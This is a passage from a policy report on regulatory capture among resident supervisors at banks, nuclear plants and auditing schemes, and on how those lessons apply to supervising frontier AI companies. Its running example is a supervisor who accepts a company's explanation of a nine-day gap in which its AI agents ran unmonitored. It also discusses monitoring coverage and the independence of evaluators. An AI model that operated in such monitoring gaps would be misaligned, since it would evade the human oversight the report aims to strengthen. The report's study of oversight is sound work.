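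The FDIC generally accepted the recommendation and promised new procedures by June 2025. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still called for action to make the agency's escalation decisions independent and evidence-based. The FDIC has made more progress on a related problem, tracking its less serious recommendations to banks. It previously had no central list of them, so its headquarters could not easily see which ones had been open for years or whether several banks had the same weakness. According to GAO, the FDIC had built tracking systems by August 2025.

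### Why examiners keep quiet

Vetting meetings work only if the people in them speak up. In November 2014, the Federal Reserve asked its inspector general to find out whether officials heard about "divergent views among an examination team" (Treasury & Risk, 2014). Senators were due to question the New York Fed's president the next day about its closeness to the banks, after the release of Carmen Segarra's recordings.

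The inspector general's office sent a survey to all 1,029 employees who supervised large financial institutions at ten regional Reserve Banks, and 737 completed it. The office also interviewed more than 240 people. About 72% of respondents agreed it was safe to speak up at their Reserve Bank, and 84% were comfortable giving their opinions to their own manager. They were less comfortable doing so with more senior people. The survey asked respondents to choose the biggest obstacle to sharing their views with their Reserve Bank's management, and then with the officials who made decisions for the whole Federal Reserve System.

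| Response | Reserve Bank management | System decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable sharing views | 54.1% | 43.1% |
| Fear of not being seen as a team player | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Need for complete confidence in the view first | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Belief that nobody would act on it | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| Fear of retaliation | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Legal protection addresses only the fear of retaliation, which fewer than one in ten respondents chose in either case. Adding those who feared not seeming a team player brings the total to 21.5% for local management and 15.8% for the top officials. Many of the others thought that speaking up would be pointless or that they had to be certain first. Joan kept quiet at the safety meeting because she was not certain, and a law against retaliation would not have made her more confident.

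The Federal Reserve OIG noted that managers contributed to this by telling employees to do their homework before raising a concern. The advice is sensible, but it can delay a warning for months, especially when the firm holds the information that would settle the question. A better rule for a resident might be to report a doubt early and label it as a doubt.

Teams differed widely. On one New York team, several people praised leaders who asked for everyone's opinion before giving their own. On another, more than a quarter of the members interviewed said they feared retaliation or had in the past. Leaders had restricted their access to the bank's managers, and two members said that finding weaknesses would interfere with the leaders' efforts to build a relationship with the bank. A leader replied that recruits from industry sometimes raised trivial issues and needed time to learn how to present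 a problem.

The evaluation comes closest to describing capture in its discussion of that second team. But the inspector general could not determine whose account was right, and the team's survey scores came from only six people, so the 17% who said that management highly valued their opinions was one person.

The Federal Reserve's own review of its supervision was more favourable. It found that 95% of the staff interviewed felt able to raise differing opinions, according to beSpacific. The two exercises used different questions and different respondents, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, staff may be less frank with their own organisation, which is a reason for an agency to have an outsider conduct this kind of survey.

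Both reviews found that employees had no formal way to take a disagreement to senior leaders. The forms that teams sent to senior committees had no question about whether anyone had objected. One team argued for lowering a bank's earnings rating, but its senior officer decided to leave it unchanged. Committee members usually asked about ratings that had changed, so nothing would have prompted them to ask about this one. The Federal Reserve agreed to set up a formal channel, and by 2024 each Reserve Bank had a process for recording and reviewing divergent views.

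The inspector general doubted that formal systems would be enough. An anonymous hotline may confirm employees' suspicion that speaking openly is dangerous. Some examiners also did not know whether the ethics officers and ombudsmen who took complaints could legally see confidential bank information. A resident at an AI company would have the same difficulty if the person handling her complaint had no right to see the company's secrets.

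The San Francisco Fed was among the more open Reserve Banks in the survey. About 76% of its respondents felt safe speaking up, and it scored 12 points above average for explaining decisions to staff. But more than a fifth told the inspector general that the System's decision-makers would not act on their views. Eight years after the survey, SVB failed under the San Francisco Fed's supervision. The case suggests that willingness to speak up has limited use when nobody has to act on what people say, though the examiners responsible for SVB may not have taken part in the survey.

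### The NRC's differing views procedures

The NRC gives employees two formal ways to disagree with the agency. Employees first try to settle the matter with colleagues and managers. If that fails while the agency's position is still under review, they can use one of the two, the non-concurrence process. They decline to sign off on the document and explain why in writing, and their managers must respond in writing before issuing it.

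Once the agency has adopted a position, she can submit a differing professional opinion instead. Traditionally, a panel of three, including one member chosen from a list she proposed, reviewed the opinion and reported to a senior manager. The manager made the decision, which she could appeal to the agency's executive director.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013 to argue that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. He received a hearing and a written answer, but the panel disagreed with him and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. Whoever was right about the faults, he still took a stricter view than his managers after several years at the plant.

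The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, but its staff use the two procedures about ten times or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Perhaps they settle nearly all disagreements informally. They may also think a formal objection would damage their careers or achieve nothing. An internal NRC study of reprisal and its chilling effect on staff, completed in 2018, found that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it.

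Research on companies is another reason not to be reassured by a low number. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports made by employees of American public companies through internal hotlines and similar systems. Companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The study cannot prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer rules. But it suggests that heavy use of a channel is often a good sign, so an agency should probably worry if its residents never disagree with it.

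The NRC's procedures have also been slow. A non-concurrence took 59 business days on average, and the agency often missed its target of 135 business days for a differing professional opinion. In the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear licensing, Congress told the NRC to make a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules proportionate to its importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) similarly recommended faster decisions and ways to resolve disputes without escalating them.

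The NRC changed the rules in March 2026. It now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. The staff who handle a case will work on nothing else until they finish it. They will first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, then use a new screening tool to rank its importance for safety. That ranking determines how much effort the agency will put into the issue. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

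A quick answer is valuable because a dissent is of little use if the answer comes after the plant has restarted. The NRC's executive director for operations, Mike King, says the reviews will be just as thorough. But both trials were non-concurrences, and 21 business days may be too short for a new engineering analysis.

The screening is riskier because a dissenter and her managers often disagree about how much a problem matters for safety. If Joan had reported nine days of unmonitored agents and her agency shared the company's view of "coverage gaps", the screener would have ranked her concern as minor and given it little attention. It would be safer if someone outside the dissenter's chain of command did the ranking and she could challenge it.

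### Appointing someone to disagree

An agency whose staff rarely object could appoint someone to object. Kwak recommends this as a defence against cultural capture, and Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, list such "devil's advocates" among the ways to prevent capture. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also listed "designating contrarians" as a good practice. One former team leader argued against the team's conclusions regardless of personal opinion, which made the examiners look for their best argument.

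Experiments give the idea some support. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier studies and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a plan than when they only received an expert's recommendation. But someone who really disagrees seems to be more useful. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, including one who was assigned a position they were known to hold. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with any of the three.

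People may take a sincere objector more seriously because she is risking something, while they can dismiss an appointed one as just doing the job. Answering a token objection may also make a group more confident in its original view. The participants in these experiments were strangers who met briefly, so the results may not apply to colleagues who discuss the same company every week.

An appointed critic could still help a resident team, because its members may all have come to accept the company's explanations, leaving no sincere objector. The agency would do better to invite someone likely to disagree sincerely, such as a resident from a rival company or an engineer who has never visited the building. That person could ask Joan how she knows the sandbox was closed.

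### Whom do AI whistleblower laws protect?

AI whistleblower rules mostly protect company staff. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it how the investigation is going. Tomas would probably qualify, but Joan would not because she works for a different organisation.

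The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by covering independent contractors. That might help an evaluator who has her own contract with the company. It is less clear whether it would help a civil servant or a METR employee, whose agreement with the company was made by METR.

European law fits an outside resident better. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover such reports from August 2026. The directive protects people who learn about a breach through their work, including contractors and their staff. It treats the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and also protects the organisation that employs the whistleblower. But it applies only to breaches of EU law, so a resident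 who thought a company was behaving legally but recklessly might have no protection.

Residents employed by the US government would have the general protection federal employees receive for disclosing a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. This would matter most if their own agency punished them. Protection also depends on the details of such statutes, as Segarra found when an appeals court upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit.

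Most of these laws protect a person's job, but an outside evaluator has more reason to fear losing access. If a METR employee angered OpenAI, METR would probably still employ her, but OpenAI could decline to invite METR back. METR's investigators admitted that concern about future access had affected their judgement calls. American whistleblower law offers little protection against this, because a company that has no duty to admit evaluators can refuse them without giving a reason.

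Even a resident with full legal protection needs someone to take her concern to. An independent evaluator needs a named official who can receive trade secrets and must respond. Otherwise, she may have to choose between staying silent and breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### When the supervisor sees no problem

None of this would have helped with the nine-day gap at Joan's company. Joan deleted her draft, so there was no open concern to which a trigger or deadline could apply, and no finding for her manager to alter. She didn't need a dissent channel either, because she agreed with everyone. A supervisor who sincerely shares the company's view has nothing to blow the whistle about, and could easily end up on the panel that reviews a colleague's dissent.

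A trigger that depends on an event can work without the supervisor's judgement. Under American banking law, for example, regulators must take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls below certain levels, whatever its examiners think of the managers. But the rule had no effect at SVB or Signature, because capital was not the warning sign that mattered. At the end of 2022, SVB's parent company had a capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature had a ratio of 10%. Both exceeded the legal requirement.

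Since 2011, GAO has wanted additional triggers based on weaknesses such as poor management or exposure to rising interest rates. Congress had not acted by February 2026. FDIC officials thought such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the 2023 failures, but warned that the next crisis might have different causes.

At Joan's company, a comparable rule might send her agency an automatic notice whenever a group of agents went unrecorded for more than a day. Headquarters would have known about the gap more than a week before she first spoke to Tomas about it. Someone would still have to choose the right trigger. A notice tied to the company's quarterly target of 95% would never have gone out, because the company recorded 98%.

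## Do distance, larger teams and independent payment work better?

Independent payment has the best evidence of the three. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them, although these auditors had mostly lied for money, not because they had come to share the factories' views. Larger teams seem to make inspections stricter. American bank regulators have argued since 2013 about moving examiners out of the banks, but nobody appears to have measured whether moving them changes what they find.

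### Moving examiners out of the banks

In 2013 the OCC invited supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose large banks had survived the financial crisis well, to review its work. Their report (OCC, 2013) recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices and continuing the resident programme only "on a much smaller scale".

The reviewers favored moving examiners to a shared office partly because of the risk of capture. Some examiners had worked at the same bank for many years, and the reviewers feared they would "get stale" and become too familiar with its middle managers. An examiner who knows only one bank also has nothing to compare it with, and may assume that its controls are adequate. In a shared office, examiners from different banks could talk to one another, and specialists in short supply could work on several banks. This was expert opinion formed after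 nine days on site, and the reviewers had not tested whether relocation works.

The OCC (2014) agreed to reduce the number of on-site examiners over time, move some of them into a group of specialists who worked across banks, and expand that group from 21 people to 100. The group grew, but a follow-up review for the OCC (2016) found that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked on site, and urged the agency to "redouble its efforts".

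In 2017, in his second week as head of the OCC, the former banker Joseph Otting cancelled its plan to move examiners out of the banks. The agency cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the burden of travelling to and from the banks. According to American Banker, the OCC had 517 examiners inside banks by then, up from 430 in 2015. The New York Fed had been planning a similar move for most of its roughly 200 resident examiners, but only a few had left.

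Otting said that other reforms, such as rotation, already protected examiners from capture. However, GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the rotation policy covered only about 23% of the staff in large-bank supervision, and that team leaders could satisfy it by switching to another subject at the same bank. The OCC's risk managers had not formally analysed how keeping examiners on site might affect capture. They tracked the risk by the tone of the agency's press coverage and compliance with the rotation rules, neither of which would have revealed Joan's deleted draft. The OCC required examiners to delete drafts of key documents, and GAO asked it to keep them. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, and its officials pointed out that capture is hard to measure.

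In September 2026 the OCC's current head, Jonathan Gould, announced limits on how many days examiners may spend at the banks they oversee. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the limits as part of a push to narrow supervision, so any protection against capture is probably a side effect. Two months earlier, bank regulators had said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it at the bank instead, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026). Examiners may therefore have to read more material at the banks in less time.

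### What a supervisor loses by leaving

Residents at large banks can use the bank's internal systems in real time and talk to managers face to face. The 2016 reviewers thought examiners could keep much of this with secure data links, video calls and a reserved room at the bank. Beyhaghi and colleagues' study of bank ratings gives them some support, because being on site made little difference to ratings at publicly traded banks. But a rating is a summary, so the study could not show whether examiners had missed a worried remark from an employee.

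Suppose Joan worked from an agency office and visited the AI company on Tuesdays. She would have fewer lunches with Tomas, and the colleague at the next desk might ask her what a "coverage gap" was. But she would still need Tomas to explain the sandbox. She might depend on him even more, because she would know fewer people who could contradict him.

Distance also does not address leniency that starts inside the agency, as may have happened at the New York Fed and at NRC headquarters.

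The OCC could have tested relocation with little extra effort. Otting's predecessor, Keith Noreika, doubted that working on site led to capture, but thought it made sense to move examiners out of banks in smaller cities such as Pittsburgh. The agency could have moved some of those teams first and compared their findings with those of teams that stayed.

### Adding another inspector

A second supervisor can ask how the first one knows that a sandbox is closed. She may also make it easier to stand up to the company, because neither has to object alone.

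In the most relevant study, *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2016), Lucija Muehlenbachs, Stefan Staubli and Mark Cohen examined inspections of offshore oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that larger inspection teams imposed more severe sanctions. Regulators may send larger teams to platforms they already suspect, so the researchers used statistical methods to separate the effect of team size from the condition of the platform.

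The result could mean that extra inspectors noticed more violations or were less willing to overlook them. Only the second explanation would be direct evidence that teams resist company pressure. The inspectors also made short visits, whereas two resident supervisors may spend years with the same engineers and with each other.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each of two residents would drop a finding like Joan's 30% of the time, and that the agency hears about it unless both drop it. If they judge independently, both will drop it 9% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher. Writing r for the correlation between their decisions, it becomes:

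Chance that both drop the finding = 0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

The chance is 19.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 30% with a correlation of 1, at which point the second resident adds nothing. Two people who share an office and hear the same explanations could easily come to agree about most things. The calculation also assumes that either resident can report a problem alone. The benefit is smaller if the senior resident can overrule the junior one.

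No study appears to have compared the objectivity of the NRC's pairs of residents with that of inspectors who work alone. Davis-Besse was short of a resident for about a year, but a second inspector with the same poor training in corrosion might also have missed the damage.

Each additional resident costs another salary and takes a qualified person away from other work. If the main worry is that residents start to think alike, an agency might do better to spend the money on visits by someone from elsewhere.

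### Comparing companies with one another

Visitors with experience of other companies are useful partly because they have seen other ways of doing things. In a horizontal examination, supervisors look at one issue, such as how banks plan their capital, across several firms at once. If Joan's agency examined how companies monitor AI agents this way, it might find that another company received an alert whenever its software stopped recording for an hour. The nine-day gap in recording at Joan's company would then look much worse, whatever the company called it.

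The 2013 reviewers wanted the OCC to do more of these comparisons. At one of the foreign agencies, specialists spent more than 30% of their review time at large banks on them. The banks also liked the idea, because they wanted to know how their rivals managed risk. By 2016 the OCC's expanded group of specialists was helping to plan examinations of individual banks, and the returning reviewers heard that it was a success. But the specialists still had no routine say in the banks' ratings, and their workload was growing.

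The Federal Reserve's programme for the largest banks also mixes staff from the Board in Washington and four Reserve Banks, according to regreport.info (2017), which quotes GAO as warning that risks of capture nevertheless "span various aspects" of the programme. A comparison is also of little use if nobody follows it up. One of the Fed's comparisons led to a recommendation for a full examination of JPMorgan's investment office, but nobody followed it up.

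Another weakness of comparison is that a company can do as well as its rivals and still be unsafe. If every AI company left some agents unmonitored, a horizontal examination could make the practice look normal. Banks before 2008 shared many assumptions about risk, and an examiner who had seen all of them might have become more confident in those assumptions. No study appears to have tested whether supervisors who take part in horizontal examinations become less lenient toward the firm they supervise.

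Supervisors can also visit other sites themselves. Since June 2026, the NRC has required residents at nuclear fuel plants to spend at least one week a year inspecting elsewhere "to enhance objectivity". They can join a team inspection or get to know the site where they serve as backup. With a manager's approval, they may go to a reactor instead.

A week at another plant is cheap, and nobody has to move house. Joining a team inspection there is probably more useful than a familiarisation visit, because the resident can see how other inspectors judge a problem that she might have let pass. But a week is about 2% of the year, and she goes back to the same colleagues afterwards. The visit also doesn't bring anyone new to her own plant. The rule is too recent for anyone to know whether it works.

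### Fewer outside visits to nuclear plants

The NRC is reducing the number of outsiders who check a nuclear power plant. In March 2026 its commissioners approved changes to the baseline programme, the inspections every plant receives regardless of its record. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, these would cut baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports the reduction as from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Each plant keeps its two residents, who will take over some of the work of the regional offices' visiting teams.

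The change to one team inspection, which checks whether the company finds and fixes its own problems, shows how much outside scrutiny a plant could lose. The team used to have four members and visit every two years, but will now have two members and visit every three, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* explains. This cuts the average from two visiting inspectors a year to two thirds of one. The commissioners also narrowed the inspection's scope, although inspections of this kind had produced more findings than any other.

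Engineering inspections will become less frequent too. NRC staff had proposed a combined inspection every year, which would have reduced engineering inspection time from 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners chose to hold it every three years instead. If each inspection still takes 175 hours, that averages about 58 hours a year.

The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many inspections found very little. This is a good reason to stop looking for problems that rarely occur, but a weaker reason to leave more of the inspecting to residents, because a visiting inspector who finds nothing still confirms that the resident didn't miss anything obvious. The agency also raised the threshold for recording minor problems, which may remove early signs that a resident's standards are slipping. It made these changes in the same year that it let residents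 stay at a plant for up to ten years.

The cuts may make residents more objective. Residents will have more free hours, which the NRC plans to use to staff other inspections. If those inspections are at other plants, residents will have more to compare their own plant with. The commissioners have asked for a review of the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin. That would be a good time to check whether plants with fewer outside visits also have fewer reported problems, and whether later failures reveal problems that the residents missed.

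### Paying and assigning auditors independently

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause serious pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. A random 240 continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

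- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

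Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories in the reformed group also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest amount relative to how much factories differed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear once the regulator could see their real emissions.

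This is the strongest evidence for any remedy that changes how supervisors work, because the researchers chose the factories at random and measured the pollution itself. But they introduced the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements alone might have been enough, but an agency that could afford only one change would not know which to choose.

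The experiment also dealt mainly with material capture. Some auditors worked at factories under both the old and new rules, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, and changed their reports when the incentives favored honesty. Joan, by contrast, sincerely believed the gap was unimportant, and paying her from a different fund would not have changed her mind.

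Parts of the package might still help with someone like her. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a supervisor who already shares its views. Repeating a measurement can expose an honest mistake as well as a lie, but only if a second person can measure the same thing in the same way. That is much easier with chimney dust than with a judgement about whether a sandbox is safe. Moore and colleagues' experiment with auditors suggests that payment may affect sincere judgement too.

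Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners already have some of this independence, because the firms neither hire them nor choose them individually. GAO still lists industry funding as a possible threat to a regulator's independence, since some agencies depend on fees from the firms they regulate. A company has much less power over its supervisors if it must pay the fee whatever they find than if it can withhold it. The company regains some of that power if it can switch regulators, as American banks sometimes can.

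Independent pay also leaves open the prospect of a later job at the company. When an OCC examiner accepts a post at a bank she recently examined, a colleague who covers a similar subject at another bank is supposed to review her work for signs of favouritism. GAO counted 16 such reviews from 2015 to 2017, one of which noted a possible ethics violation. In three other cases, examiners left for banks they had worked on within the past year and nobody reviewed their work. The OCC designed this check to catch people who had traded leniency for a job, but the reviewer also checks whether the evidence supported each decision. An agency could use the same method on a sample of residents who have no plans to leave, which might reveal leniency unrelated to money.

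### Giving two agencies the same company

A second agency could notice problems that the first has learned to ignore. Its staff have different managers and different relationships with the company, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The best evidence is Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of federal and state bank supervisors. It shows that two agencies can judge the same bank differently, but it does not show that either had been captured.

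The main drawback is confusion about who is responsible, as happened between the New York Fed and the OCC at JPMorgan. Agencies that try to agree on everything also act slowly. The OCC's 2013 reviewers found that its wish to cooperate with other agencies had delayed new policies. Examiners who had identified a risk then had to contain it bank by bank, without a rule to support them. The reviewers recommended deadlines and clear criteria for when the OCC should act alone, and by 2016 they thought it had become more willing to do so.

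Overlap therefore seems most useful when each agency makes its own judgement and tells the other what it has decided not to examine. The company will have to answer some questions twice. Agencies can reduce this repetition by sharing documents, but if they share their conclusions too early, the second judgement is no longer independent.

### Limiting social contact

Agencies can also try to prevent friendships from forming. The NRC discourages residents from socialising with plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. At the banks, examiners work in separate offices. Noreika, who had been a lawyer for banks, recalled that the OCC's area was "entirely sacred space" and that bankers could not eat lunch with the examiners.

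Such rules cost little and would have ended Joan's weekly lunches with Tomas. They would not have stopped him from explaining the gap to her at his desk, because asking him about it was part of her job. They also can't do much about admiration for a company's senior researchers. A strict rule might make employees less willing to mention worries informally, and hearing such worries is one of the main reasons to have a resident. Nuclear residents are also likely to meet plant employees in town anyway.

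No study appears to have tested whether limits on socialising change what supervisors report. The record in bank supervision is not encouraging, since Beim found excessive deference at the New York Fed even though its examiners also had separate offices. Disclosure of personal ties could help an agency avoid sending someone to supervise a friend, but only if managers use the information. GAO found that the OCC collected information on employees' conflicts of interest but did not require managers to check it before assigning people to a bank.

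## Which remedies fit supervision inside AI companies?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists eight measures against capture. An agency could rotate supervisors at least every five years, move on-site work to its own offices, and make supervisors wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised. It could run more horizontal examinations, divide responsibility among overlapping agencies, and have another organisation review its supervisors' work. It could also hire people with varied intellectual backgrounds and appoint a devil's advocate. Bennett quotes the list and thinks an AI supervisor could borrow from it without much difficulty.

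That is true of some of the measures but not all of them.

| Remedy | Strength of evidence elsewhere | What changes inside an AI company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Moderate: newcomers often report more, but some audit studies found no benefit | The few companies are rivals, and knowledge of each one dates quickly | Handovers, and secrets that travel with the resident |
| Off-site work | Weak: nobody seems to have measured its effect on findings | The most sensitive material has to stay on the premises | Fewer informal conversations with staff |
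| Cooling-off period | Weak, and mainly relevant to material capture | Evaluators and company staff come from the same small field | Fewer qualified applicants |
| Horizontal examinations | Weak: no test of their effect on leniency | If every company has the same flaw, it may look normal | One team handles several companies' secrets |
| Overlapping agencies | Moderate: two agencies often judge the same bank differently | A third-party evaluator could give the second opinion | Repeated questions and unclear responsibility |
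| Peer review | Moderate: repeat inspections of nursing homes found missed problems | Reviewers may be friends of the resident or the staff | A second team needs the same access |
| Varied hiring | Weak: indirect support from experiments on sincere dissent | Recruits from other fields depend more on the company's explanations | Longer training |
| Devil's advocate | Moderate, but only from short experiments | Very little | Objections may become a routine |

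The list omits deadlines that force someone to decide and payment that the firm does not control, two remedies that did comparatively well in other industries. Deadlines would transfer easily to an AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a concern should go to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Independent payment matters less for the supervisors Wills describes, who are public servants, but it matters a great deal for third-party evaluators.

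### Moving residents between rivals

A resident who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI takes Anthropic's secrets with her. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much of a resident's knowledge would be sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A resident could reveal such information unintentionally, for example by looking surprised when an OpenAI engineer describes a training method.

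*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American companies at the frontier and gives the handling of new algorithmic secrets as an example of what a regulator might need to watch. Under a simple rotation policy, the regulator's staff would carry such secrets from one competitor to the next.

But Wills also hopes that supervisors will spread good safety practices between developers, and a resident who has worked at two companies is well placed to do this. Her agency would have to tell her what she may repeat. She could probably say that another company gets an alert when its monitoring stops, but not how that company trains its models. Many cases would be less clear. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they covered.

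Residents could spend a year at the agency's headquarters between postings. AI methods change so fast that many of the secrets they had learned would lose value in that time, although an unfixed security weakness would still be dangerous. During that year, they could review other residents' findings, including those their colleagues had dropped.

Rotation among so few companies could also leave the residents with one shared outlook. After ten years, most of them would have worked together and learned from the same engineers, who change employers too. A resident who moved to a new company would then already be used to its assumptions. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep recruiting people from outside this group.

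### How long should an AI posting last?

Much of what a nuclear inspector learns in the first two years remains useful for the rest of the posting, but a resident at an AI company might spend the spring learning how the company monitors its agents and find a different system in place by autumn. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of a resident's knowledge lasts longer, such as who really makes the decisions and which managers play down bad news. Still, a veteran's advantage over a newcomer is probably smaller at an AI company than at a reactor.

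Newcomers who already know the field may also learn faster. METR completed its assessment of Anthropic in eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. But that assessment covered only one question, and a resident has to understand much more of the company.

The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose an agency has 40 residents at five companies, and each newcomer works beside her predecessor for six months. If T is the number of years between handovers in each post, the overlap requires:

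Extra full-time posts = 40 × 0.5 / T

| Tour length | Handovers a year | Extra full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 20 |
| 3 years | about 13 | about 7 |
| 5 years | 8 | 4 |

One-year tours would increase the number of posts by half, which is hard to justify. The choice between three-year and five-year tours is much closer, because five-year tours save fewer than three posts out of about 47, or roughly 6%. Since the fourth and fifth years make up 40% of a five-year tour, the saving disappears if residents do about 14% worse in those years than in the first three. That is about the size of the drop among Florida's returning restaurant inspectors, though nobody knows whether residents would behave similarly.

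Longer tours make more sense at a nuclear plant, where learning the job takes about 18 months and outgoing and incoming residents would need to overlap for that long. Five-year tours would require 8 fewer posts than the 60 needed with three-year tours, and this saving would disappear only if residents did more than about a third worse in their last two years. For an AI company, Wills's five-year maximum looks a little long, and three years seems a better starting point if newcomers really can learn the job in six months.

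Shorter tours also spread secrets more widely. Over five years, a resident who changed companies every year would see inside all five, while one on three-year tours would see inside two.

Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, most of whom do not evaluate models. An agency could not hire 40 residents from the existing evaluation organisations without emptying them.

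### Splitting the work between two offices

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Residents who need to examine the weights should therefore do so on the company's premises, as Bennett recommends. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

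Residents also need the company's internal records because, as Apollo Research points out, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses the model. Joan found the nine-day gap in such records, not by testing a model.

But she could have decided what the gap meant away from the people responsible for it, by collecting evidence at the company from Monday to Wednesday and writing her findings at the agency's office on Thursday and Friday. She would have missed the Thursday meeting at which several people nodded, and a colleague there might have asked to see the network records. The agency would need a secure office to protect her notes, but the weights would never leave the company. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but it would keep most of the benefits of residence.

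The second office would also have to be separate from the industry. Gyges quotes a disclosure by METR that it works from Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley that also hosts some AI company staff. An evaluator based there could leave Anthropic's office in the afternoon and meet its researchers again at dinner.

### Finding independent reviewers

METR also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Peer review would not help Joan much if her reviewer were also a friend of Tomas.

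The evaluators' own standard does not prevent this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether anyone on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. Citing METR's disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one of its evaluators at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. Another METR employee worked on a report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving that company. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

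An agency could require evaluators to disclose their employment and consulting from the past four years, and bar them from assessing a company while they are discussing a job there. These rules would be an alternative to imposing a break of several years. They would deal with most of Bak-Coleman's examples, but they would not cover friendships.

Reviewers from other industries have fewer friends at AI companies. A retired bank examiner could see that Joan had accepted Tomas's explanation without checking it, though he could not tell whether the sandbox at her company was secure. The NRC's criteria for objectivity cover this kind of verification. An agency could pair the examiner with an AI specialist to judge the technical question.

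Some variety among evaluators is already appearing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and reports early discussions with Hugging Face. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for every frontier company to admit several organisations and for evaluators to be free to explain where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

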